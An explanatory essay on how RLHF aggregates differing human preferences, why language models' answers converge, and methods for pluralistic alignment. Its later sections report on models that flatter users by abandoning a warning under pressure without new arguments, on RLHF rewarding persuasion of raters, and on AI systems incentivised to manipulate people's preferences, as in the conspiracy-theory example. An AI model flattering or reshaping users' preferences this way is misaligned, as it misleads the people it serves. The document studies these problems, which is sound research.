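This result reverses if developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and record only the winner, as many do. The method then follows what voting theorists call the Copeland rule, which counts victories and ignores their margins, so coffee ranks first because it wins both of its comparisons. A step that developers may regard as data cleaning therefore changes which drink the model recommends.

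Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose everyone in the example gets 10 points of satisfaction from a first choice and none from a third choice. If a second choice is worth 9 points, water averages 9.2 and coffee 5.1, so the Borda count picks the best answer. If a second choice is worth only 1 point, coffee still averages 5.1 but water averages 3.2, so coffee is better than water. The raters' rankings are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the rankings can distinguish them.

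In the second case, the best available answer gives about 1.6 times as much satisfaction as the one that training selects. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio it could produce, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang have applied this measure to the training of language models. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. It works directly with the comparisons instead of reducing them to one score per answer. Distortion measures only the worst case, so a method with high distortion may still do well on ordinary requests.

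The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicate options, which matters because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose the raters now compare coffee, water and three slightly different versions of the tea suggestion. Coffee still wins 51% of its comparisons, but water's share rises from 62% to about 69%, even though nobody's tastes have changed. This happens because more of water's comparisons are now against tea, which it usually beats. Developers can delete exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

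### Choosing among similar answers

If all of the answers are alike, raters cannot express some of their preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the better of the two, and the developers record one more preference for a secular reply.

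To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. Most of the prepared answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and used another model to classify their answers.

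People's values varied a good deal within every country. Most people were near the middle of both dimensions, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. Almost all of the models' English answers were secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of people's scores. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers.

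The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. Each person's position is estimated from about 14 choices across both dimensions, while each model's is estimated from its answers to every request, so chance alone would make people's positions more spread out. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer, and those are the people default models already serve. Neither problem explains why 21 models from different companies all lean the same way.

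Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training can recover the missing preferences. They used four common methods to steer models towards each end of the two dimensions, with PRISM, an existing dataset of answers from 21 models. All four methods worked poorly, because the dataset rarely included the answers that raters would have needed to choose. When a model produced four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

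To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% and 53%, and all four training methods improved. Answers from one model prompted this way worked better than independent answers from 21 models, so the models could write the missing answers but didn't by default. The researchers used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its sets of answers have judgements from at least ten people each, which makes it possible to see where people disagree.

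Better data doesn't solve the earlier problems. If developers pool the Community Alignment comparisons into one reward model and train with a small β, the model may still stop giving the religious reply, even if raters now consider it fairly.

### "Artificial Hivemind" and its re-examination

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and picked 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25, each of which answered each of the 100 requests 50 times.

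Jiang and colleagues measured similarity by using software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones are close to 0. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the researchers reported that the answers formed just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

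*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined these claims using 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A language model labelled what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest used many other images, including sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers. Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of the original answers, in which rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the dominance of one metaphor clearer. Time was also a favourable topic for finding uniformity, since its metaphors were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

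Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the comparison with unrelated requests, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, a vocabulary and a format, whoever writes them. They therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. A similarity above 0.8 is thus poor evidence that two answers say the same thing. Some of the effect remains, because even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

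Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the conclusion that only changes to training can fix the problem. When they asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became more varied on most measures. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have published a separate reply, but they concede in their paper that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

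Neither team compared the models with people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so constantly might only be imitating us. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

A later study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), does have a human baseline, though a small one. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues took 390 requests in 13 languages from an older dataset, which had about three volunteer-written answers to each, and had 23 openly available models answer the same requests.

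| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and it shows that models' answers to the same request are more similar than people's by 0.093. People's answers are still fairly similar, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the average pair of people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more similar than different models' answers.

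The models also wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, which could distort the result. Davey and colleagues checked this for answers from the same model by cutting every text to 500 characters and by counting shared strings of letters instead of using embeddings. The gap remained in both checks. They did not repeat the checks for answers from different models.

The figure for a single model may matter more in daily life, because most people consult one assistant repeatedly while hearing from many humans. But all of these figures measure how similar the outputs are, and none show that users' preferences have changed.

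*Artificial Hivemind* also tests reward models, and the re-examination does not cover that test. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers. Reward models' scores agreed less well with people's average ratings when the answers were about equally good or when the raters disagreed with one another. Some decline is unavoidable, since any scorer will have trouble ranking answers whose ratings barely differ. It still matters because training magnifies small errors. Suppose people like two answers equally, but the reward model scores one of them 0.3 points too high. A model that starts out giving both equally often and trains with β at 0.1 will end up giving the higher-scored answer about 95% of the time.

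### Where the similarity begins

Preference training may cause less of this than the theory suggests. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used the same 100 requests as Jiang and colleagues to measure the similarity of answers after each stage of training, in two families of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning on examples of good answers, before any preference training. Preference training and later reinforcement learning increased the similarity only modestly.

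Fortier and colleagues then tried to change what a model converges on. They trained an untuned model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors about other topics. When asked for metaphors about time, the model favoured the river, an image none of the examples had used. When they added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not start using it, and 48% of its metaphors were still about rivers. The model began to use an unlikely metaphor only after five to seven copies were added, whereas one copy of an already common metaphor made it more common. They conclude that the convergence comes from the first stage of training, on a large body of text, and that later stages reveal and strengthen it. The experiment covered only five topics and one fairly small model.

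Untuned models are still more varied in some settings. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares continuations of Reddit conversations by models with and without instruction tuning, and the untuned model's continuations were more varied in every pair. An untuned model can continue a text in the manner of many different writers, but Fortier and colleagues found that it gives much more uniform answers when the prompt sets it up as an assistant.

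If the starting model is already this narrow, the penalty in RLHF tends to keep it narrow. Suppose the model compares time to a river 99 times in 100 and to a thief once, and 70% of raters prefer the thief. With β at 1, training raises the thief's share only to about 2.3%. With β at 0.1, the share rises to about 98%, so the answers are nearly as uniform as before, but almost all of them now use the thief.

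## AI designs that keep differing preferences apart

Developers who want a model's answers to be less uniform have to decide what the answers should look like instead. Research on this question is called pluralistic alignment. It aims to design AI systems that represent or serve differing values and preferences instead of one average. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralistic alignment, and other researchers have widely adopted their terms.

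### One question, three kinds of answer

Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a single value. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

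*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) compares the three using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

| Form | What the assistant does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions | It omits a position that residents support, or adds one that nobody does |
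| Steerable | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if a user asks for that, and works out what follows | It ignores the request, or falls back on a stereotype |
| Distributional | Argues for one position, picked at random with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% | It gives the positions in the wrong proportions |

No single reply can do all three. Hardly any resident would answer the question by listing every position, so a model that always does so imitates them poorly. A resident who asks a distributional model once hears one position, and has a one in five chance of hearing only the case for changing nothing. If 1% of residents hold a well-supported view, an Overton answer includes it every time, while a distributional model gives it once in a hundred replies. A distributional model also repeats harmful views in proportion to how many residents hold them, unless the developers first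 filter out unreasonable answers. An Overton model can make a fringe position look as respectable as the others.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton form of pluralism for advice, the steerable form for customised assistants and the distributional form for simulating surveys. Each form also needs its own test, and a single number can be misleading. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70% of a group choose the first of three answers, 20% the second and 10% the third, while a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only 10% of the model's answers are misallocated, which looks like a good match, but it never gives the third answer.

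### A reward model for each group

Ordinary RLHF trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on how badly the result serves any one group. The bound rises as the group gets smaller and as its preferences become more distinctive. Their alternative gives each group its own reward model. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they do need to choose the number of groups and to know which rater made each comparison. The method has four steps:

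1. Start with a rough reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts his or her choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own raters, and repeat step 2 until the assignments stop changing.
4. Train the language model. At each step, find the group whose average score is currently lowest and adjust the model to raise it.

Written as an objective, with *r*<sub>*u*</sub> for the reward model of group *u* and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, this is:

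$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose one answer scores 10 with a majority of 80% and 0 with the minority, a second scores 0 with the majority and 10 with the minority, and a compromise scores 6 with both. The first answer has the highest average score, at 8 against 6 for the compromise. Leaving the penalty aside, MaxMin-RLHF chooses the compromise, because no mixture of the other two gives the worse-off group more than 5. The minority is better off than under averaging, but everyone gets the same answer. If the compromise scored 4, the method would give each of the first two answers half the time, even if the minority were 1% of the population. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the older method of maximising a weighted sum of the groups' scores. MaxMin-RLHF is equivalent to using the weights that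 make the highest achievable total as low as possible, so a group's size doesn't affect its weight.

The method also has to compare scores across groups, the problem Harsanyi's theorem left unsolved for Ann and Ben. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score in a reward model would be harmless in ordinary RLHF. Here, doing so in one group's model could change which group counts as worst off. Developers have to choose a common scale, and the preference comparisons don't determine which one is right.

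In a first test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated raters, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test was an easy one because a review can readily satisfy both preferences.

A second test used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 acting as the raters. When one group outnumbered a second by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than chance. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's. By the second group's preferences, the ordinarily trained model won about 45% of the time and the MaxMin model won 56% to 60%, with almost no loss for the larger group. However, the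 MaxMin reward models seem to have learned from two groups of equal size. Compared with ordinary training on an equal mix, MaxMin's gain for the second group was only 2 to 8 percentage points, measured on 50 requests.

### Ensembles that reproduce a split

Some datasets don't record who made each comparison, which rules out sorting raters into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the share of raters who preferred each answer in a pair. It trains a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, and gives each one a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair, the models that score an answer higher have the same share of the total weight as the share of raters who preferred that answer.

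Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer in favour of car-free streets to one against. Three reward models with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can match this split exactly if the first two rank the answer in favour higher and the third ranks it lower. A single reward model can only give 100% or 0%, so its closest match is 100% in favour, which is off by 0.3, a squared error of 0.09.

To build an ensemble, the researchers fit a reward model to the raters' shares and measure how far its votes differ from those shares. They train a second model on the first one's errors, recalculate the weights, and keep adding models in the same way. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but they proved that good approximations need not be large. The size needed depends on how much error the developers will tolerate, not on the number of raters. On four datasets, three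 of them with human raters, ensembles of two to four reward models were usually better calibrated than any one model voting alone could be. Going beyond about six models made little difference.

This comparison slightly understates what a single reward model captures, since an ordinary one already records a split in preferences as a gap between two scores. Preference collapse happens later, when developers train the language model, and they could avoid it by training a separate language model on each reward model in the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues had the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 requests and found that the rankings differed, but they did not train the separate language models.

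In principle, one ensemble could provide all three forms of pluralism. All the language models could answer a question, giving the user an Overton-style list. The system could instead return the answer that best fits the user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. *VISPA* (2026) proposes a method for providing the same three forms without any training. For each request, the method selects relevant values from a shared list, shifts the model's internal activity towards each of them, and combines the resulting comments in whichever form the developer wants.

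Ignoring raters' identities hides which opinions the same people hold. If half of the raters favour car-free streets and half favour higher property taxes, the same people might want both, or nobody might. A calibrated reward model might therefore combine opinions that no actual person holds together. Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many populations could produce the same shares of support, so they aim only to match those shares. They also deliberately keep ensembles small because they worry that fitting a model to every individual would create echo chambers.

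### Reward models for individuals

Other researchers try to fit a reward model to each person. The simplest method adds a user's past choices, or a written summary of them, to the reward model's prompt to predict the user's next choice. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes further training at the time of use. It evaluates methods on three common benchmarks, but their "users" are partly artificial. In two benchmarks, the users differ along fixed dimensions of answer quality, and in the third, each user is a combination of existing reward models. Success on these benchmarks shows that a method can recover a built-in pattern, but real people may be less consistent.

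*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's questions and lists of what each person wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the person's requirements and another that deliberately avoided them. The best reward model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic. Five reward models fine-tuned on the data, most of them using methods designed for personalisation, scored between 49% and 68%, where guessing would score 50%.

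Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personal preferences, but the main test gave the general-purpose models no information about the user. Given that, the models did surprisingly well. One reason is that the answers also differed in general quality. Human judges rated the right answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the wrong ones about 4.4, so a model could often choose correctly without considering the person. The benchmark also contains only one question per user, which disadvantages methods that learn from someone's history.

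### Keeping disagreement in the training data

All of these methods need data that records disagreement, but many developers record only the majority's choice. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, published at the AAAI conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost by doing this. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five AI answers to requests about gender. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so that people would see some bad ones. About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

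The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using direct preference optimisation and five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with untrained versions of the same models.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
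| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings that everyone agreed on | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The second row of the table complicates that conclusion, because averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement as thoroughly as majority voting does. Suppose that two raters score an answer 1 for toxicity and a third scores it 5. The majority rating is 1, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. The average reflects some of the third rater's objection but doesn't show that the raters disagreed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording how strongly people object. Requiring unanimous ratings probably did poorly because it discards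 about 85% of the answers.

The outcome is also a poor measure of pluralism because most people want less toxicity, so a model can improve on it without serving different groups differently. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

Ali and colleagues found that different groups rated the same answers differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, but only by 0.035, which is less than half the gap between majority voting and keeping every rating. People within each group also disagreed considerably. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

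Demographic categories are a crude way to divide raters. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, instead inferred short written descriptions of people's values from their past judgements. Groups based on these descriptions predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. This result favours methods that sort raters by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, over methods that sort them by sex or race.

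### Whose preferences count

A claim that a model represents people's preferences means little until someone specifies which people. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects that were available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 specified both the form of pluralism they pursued and the measured human population they compared the model with. Of these 29, the four works on Overton pluralism all compared the model with a population as a whole, so none checked whether the range of views looked complete to people in a particular country or minority.

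A model can be judged accurate or inaccurate depending on which population is used to test it. Suppose a city has equal numbers of cyclists and drivers, and 80% of cyclists and 20% of drivers favour car-free streets. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gives the correct citywide figure of 50% in favour. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but smaller groups have fewer respondents, which makes the estimates less reliable. A model can also exaggerate differences between groups that mostly agree.

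The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that developers decide much before anyone counts preferences. In a talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), she listed these choices: what developers mean by values, which population they ask, how they measure its answers and how they resolve conflicts. In her view, developers usually base these choices on implicit assumptions and give little justification for them. In Ali and colleagues' study, for example, the researchers chose the five scales, the subject of gender and the two countries before anyone rated anything. A rater who cared most about honesty or modesty had no scale on which to record that.

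In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls such decisions first-order choices. Second-order choices concern who has the authority to make first-order ones, and by what process. She warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which developers invite variety on minor matters while imposing a single view on important ones.

A developer could reply that every system requires some such choices, and that asking 1,000 people about five scales is still better than asking nobody. Kasirzadeh could agree, since she holds that no single way of implementing pluralism is correct. She proposes "value cards" on which developers would disclose their choices. Disclosure would let outsiders object but wouldn't give them power to change the result. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) therefore treats alignment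 as a matter of governance, in which institutions have to keep negotiating whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

### Flattery and the individual user

Even a model that represents a population well may agree with each person who talks to it. If every resident tells an assistant what they think about car-free streets and the assistant agrees, its replies across the city will match the 50/30/20 split, but no resident will have heard a view other than their own. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that flattery undoes pluralism in this way, and that RLHF encourages it because raters tend to reward agreement. They think a pluralistic assistant should admit the limits of its perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a reason.

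They tested this with short scripted conversations. In their example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency, and the assistant warns against it. The user complains that the assistant is too cautious but offers no new argument, and the assistant then endorses the plan. Across 198 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view after such pressure 73% of the time. Human coders judged that the model simply gave in in 49% of its changes of position and had a good reason in 18%. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved 81% of the time, and was judged to have given in in 62% of its changes and to have had a good reason in 11%.

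These figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a mistake, though the user never supplied new evidence and the model therefore had few good reasons to change its position. The coders also had to record ambiguous cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their figure for giving in as a lower bound, but this rule makes it closer to an upper bound. They present the study as an illustration, and newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

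The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though it applies to some uses more than others. Someone who asks for the best case for car-free streets wants a one-sided answer, and a steerable model should provide it. Flattery is a problem when the user asks for advice and the model treats their opinion as an instruction. An Overton answer would help at first, but the benefit would last only if the model stood by the answer when the user objected. Vishwarupe and colleagues also concede that what counts as a good reason depends on someone's standards, so their test leaves open whose standards count.

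### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. It says that they should avoid steering users with an agenda and should be objective by default. It also quotes a guideline that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". The default has something in common with Overton pluralism, and the guideline is a form of steerable pluralism. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both as user-level rules, which users can override. Neither requires a model to match the proportions of opinion in any population.

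OpenAI acknowledges that AI tools increasingly shape public discourse. It wants its models to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda, and the Model Spec forbids helping with targeted political manipulation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that control of AI should not be concentrated in a few hands. These commitments mainly concern deliberate influence, but a default style could slowly change what hundreds of millions of people like without any agenda behind it.

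OpenAI has also compared the Model Spec with public opinion. It asked people to rank four answers to each of a set of requests, and had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The company cautions that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement between the two rankings could therefore reflect that training instead of the Spec.

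Anthropic has written a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models, and published it in January 2026. The company hopes that the people who create powerful AI can help that AI to "embody the best in humanity". People disagree about what that best is, and Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups write such documents, so the models may take on those groups' cultural perspectives. Ali and colleagues similarly object that principles fixed in advance bypass disagreement. However, a published constitution lets critics see which values the developer chose, which is much harder when the values are implicit in thousands of raters' comparisons.

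### When the population changes

All three forms of pluralism describe a model's outputs at one moment, not what happens to users' preferences afterwards. Suppose an assistant matches the city's 50/30/20 split exactly. Over the next two years, talking to it changes residents' minds, until 90% want a broad expansion, 9% want exemptions and 1% want to keep things as they are. The developers then update the assistant to match the new figures, which makes it distributionally pluralistic again, as it was at the start.

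The other two definitions would not reveal the change either. Once only 1% of residents support keeping things as they are, that view may no longer count as reasonable, and an Overton answer could then omit it. A steerable assistant would still argue for it on request, but hardly anyone would ask. The assistant could meet all three definitions at both dates even if it had caused the whole change.

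## Systems that can change what people want

An assistant could shift a whole city's opinions without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded the shift. Russell warns of this kind of unintended influence from social media in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, writing that algorithms pursuing clicks over the long run will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable".

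### The argument about predictability

Suppose a platform shows a reader one article a day. On half of days, at random, she wants to read about politics, and on the rest about sport. The platform can't tell which kind of day it is, so it gets a click half the time whatever it shows. If she came to want politics on nine days in ten, the platform could show her politics every day and get a click 90% of the time. Suppose changing her taste takes 20 days, during which she clicks on nothing. Over 30 days, changing her taste would produce 9 clicks and leaving it alone would produce 15. Over 100 days, the figures would be 72 and 50. Changing her taste would produce more clicks over any period longer than 45 days.

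The reasoning is valid, but a real platform may not meet its conditions. The articles have to change what the reader wants enough to make up for the lost clicks. The training also has to reward the algorithm for clicks that come weeks later. An algorithm that ranks articles only by the chance of an immediate click gets no reward for changing anyone's taste. Even with the right reward, the algorithm has to learn the strategy, and a slow gain in predictability may be hard to distinguish from chance.

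The evidence is much weaker than the argument. Even proof that a platform's users had become more extreme would not settle the question, because extreme content also attracts immediate clicks, and an algorithm might show it just as often if it had no effect on anyone's preferences. A better test would randomly assign users to an algorithm that learns from later clicks or one that learns only from immediate clicks, and compare how their preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Russell co-wrote, treats as an open question whether recommender systems now in use discover harmful long-term strategies.

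### Bob and the conspiracy theories

That paper, led by Micah Carroll, formally models the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI system takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each action. Carroll and colleagues' model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, makes the person's reward function part of the state, so the system's actions can change how the person scores later actions. Each version of the person has their own reward function, and two versions may score the same action differently.

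In this model, a version of a person is a cognitive state, which includes anything that affects evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. A person can therefore become a different version without any change in preferences. For example, someone who learns that her favourite restaurant has rats will score a booking there lower, though she still wants the same things from a meal.

In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

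| Bob's state | His score for conspiracy content | His score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his preferences at that time. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the first step scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30. Converting Bob therefore gives a higher total than doing nothing over any horizon longer than two steps, although natural Bob would hate the result.

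Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences a person if it changes how their reward function is likely to develop. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that best achieves it influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, so a system can have an influence incentive without any plan to change people.

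Using Bob's first scores throughout would mean that changing him no longer changed the standard, but it can cause reward lock-in, the entrenchment of the preferences a person had when they were first measured. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured his preferences, the system would do best by showing him conspiracy theories for ever, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Measuring again later might not help, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist and would say that he liked the content.

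The same numbers also fit a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that uses only these scores can support both choices.

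### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores count. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps distinguish the objectives. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He hasn't pursued it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

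| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
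| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

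Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come closest to using real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. RLHF is more like final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, and a model can gain by flattering or persuading them along the way. Under final reward, a system earns more reward by converting Bob even over a single step, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100.

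Initial reward leads to lock-in and can also push a person away from the preferences it is based on. While Derek is ambitious, he wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one, and he ends up not wanting to be a poet. Natural shifts avoids some lock-in by using the scores people would have come to give without the system. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because without the system he would have stayed ambitious. It also doesn't reward the system for helping people develop better preferences than they would have developed alone.

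A myopic system can't plan to convert Bob, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one. Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right version of the person. They might choose the person's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster. But someone still has to decide which version of Bob is right, and they can't use the objective to decide.

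The last two objectives in the table avoid unwanted influence by allowing hardly any influence. Constrained real-time reward would leave Diana on the sofa and rule out most of the work of a therapist or teacher. ParetoUD allows influence only if every version of the person would find the policy at least as good as doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. Over three steps, natural Bob scores constant conspiracy content at −300 and doing nothing at 30, so the content fails. Doing nothing always passes, since it is compared with itself, and ParetoUD recommends it in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through.

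These small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Derek's case is less clear than Bob's, because many people would respect a man who chose poetry over happiness. Carroll and colleagues accept that readers may disagree with their verdicts. The designers of a narrow system could pick the objective that suits it, such as one that lets a fitness app nudge people who signed up for nudges. A general assistant is harder to design because its users will include people like Bob and people like Diana.

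### Looking less far ahead, or further

Limiting AI systems to planning one or two steps ahead would remove the incentive to convert Bob, but not the incentive to use clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow, and a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded.

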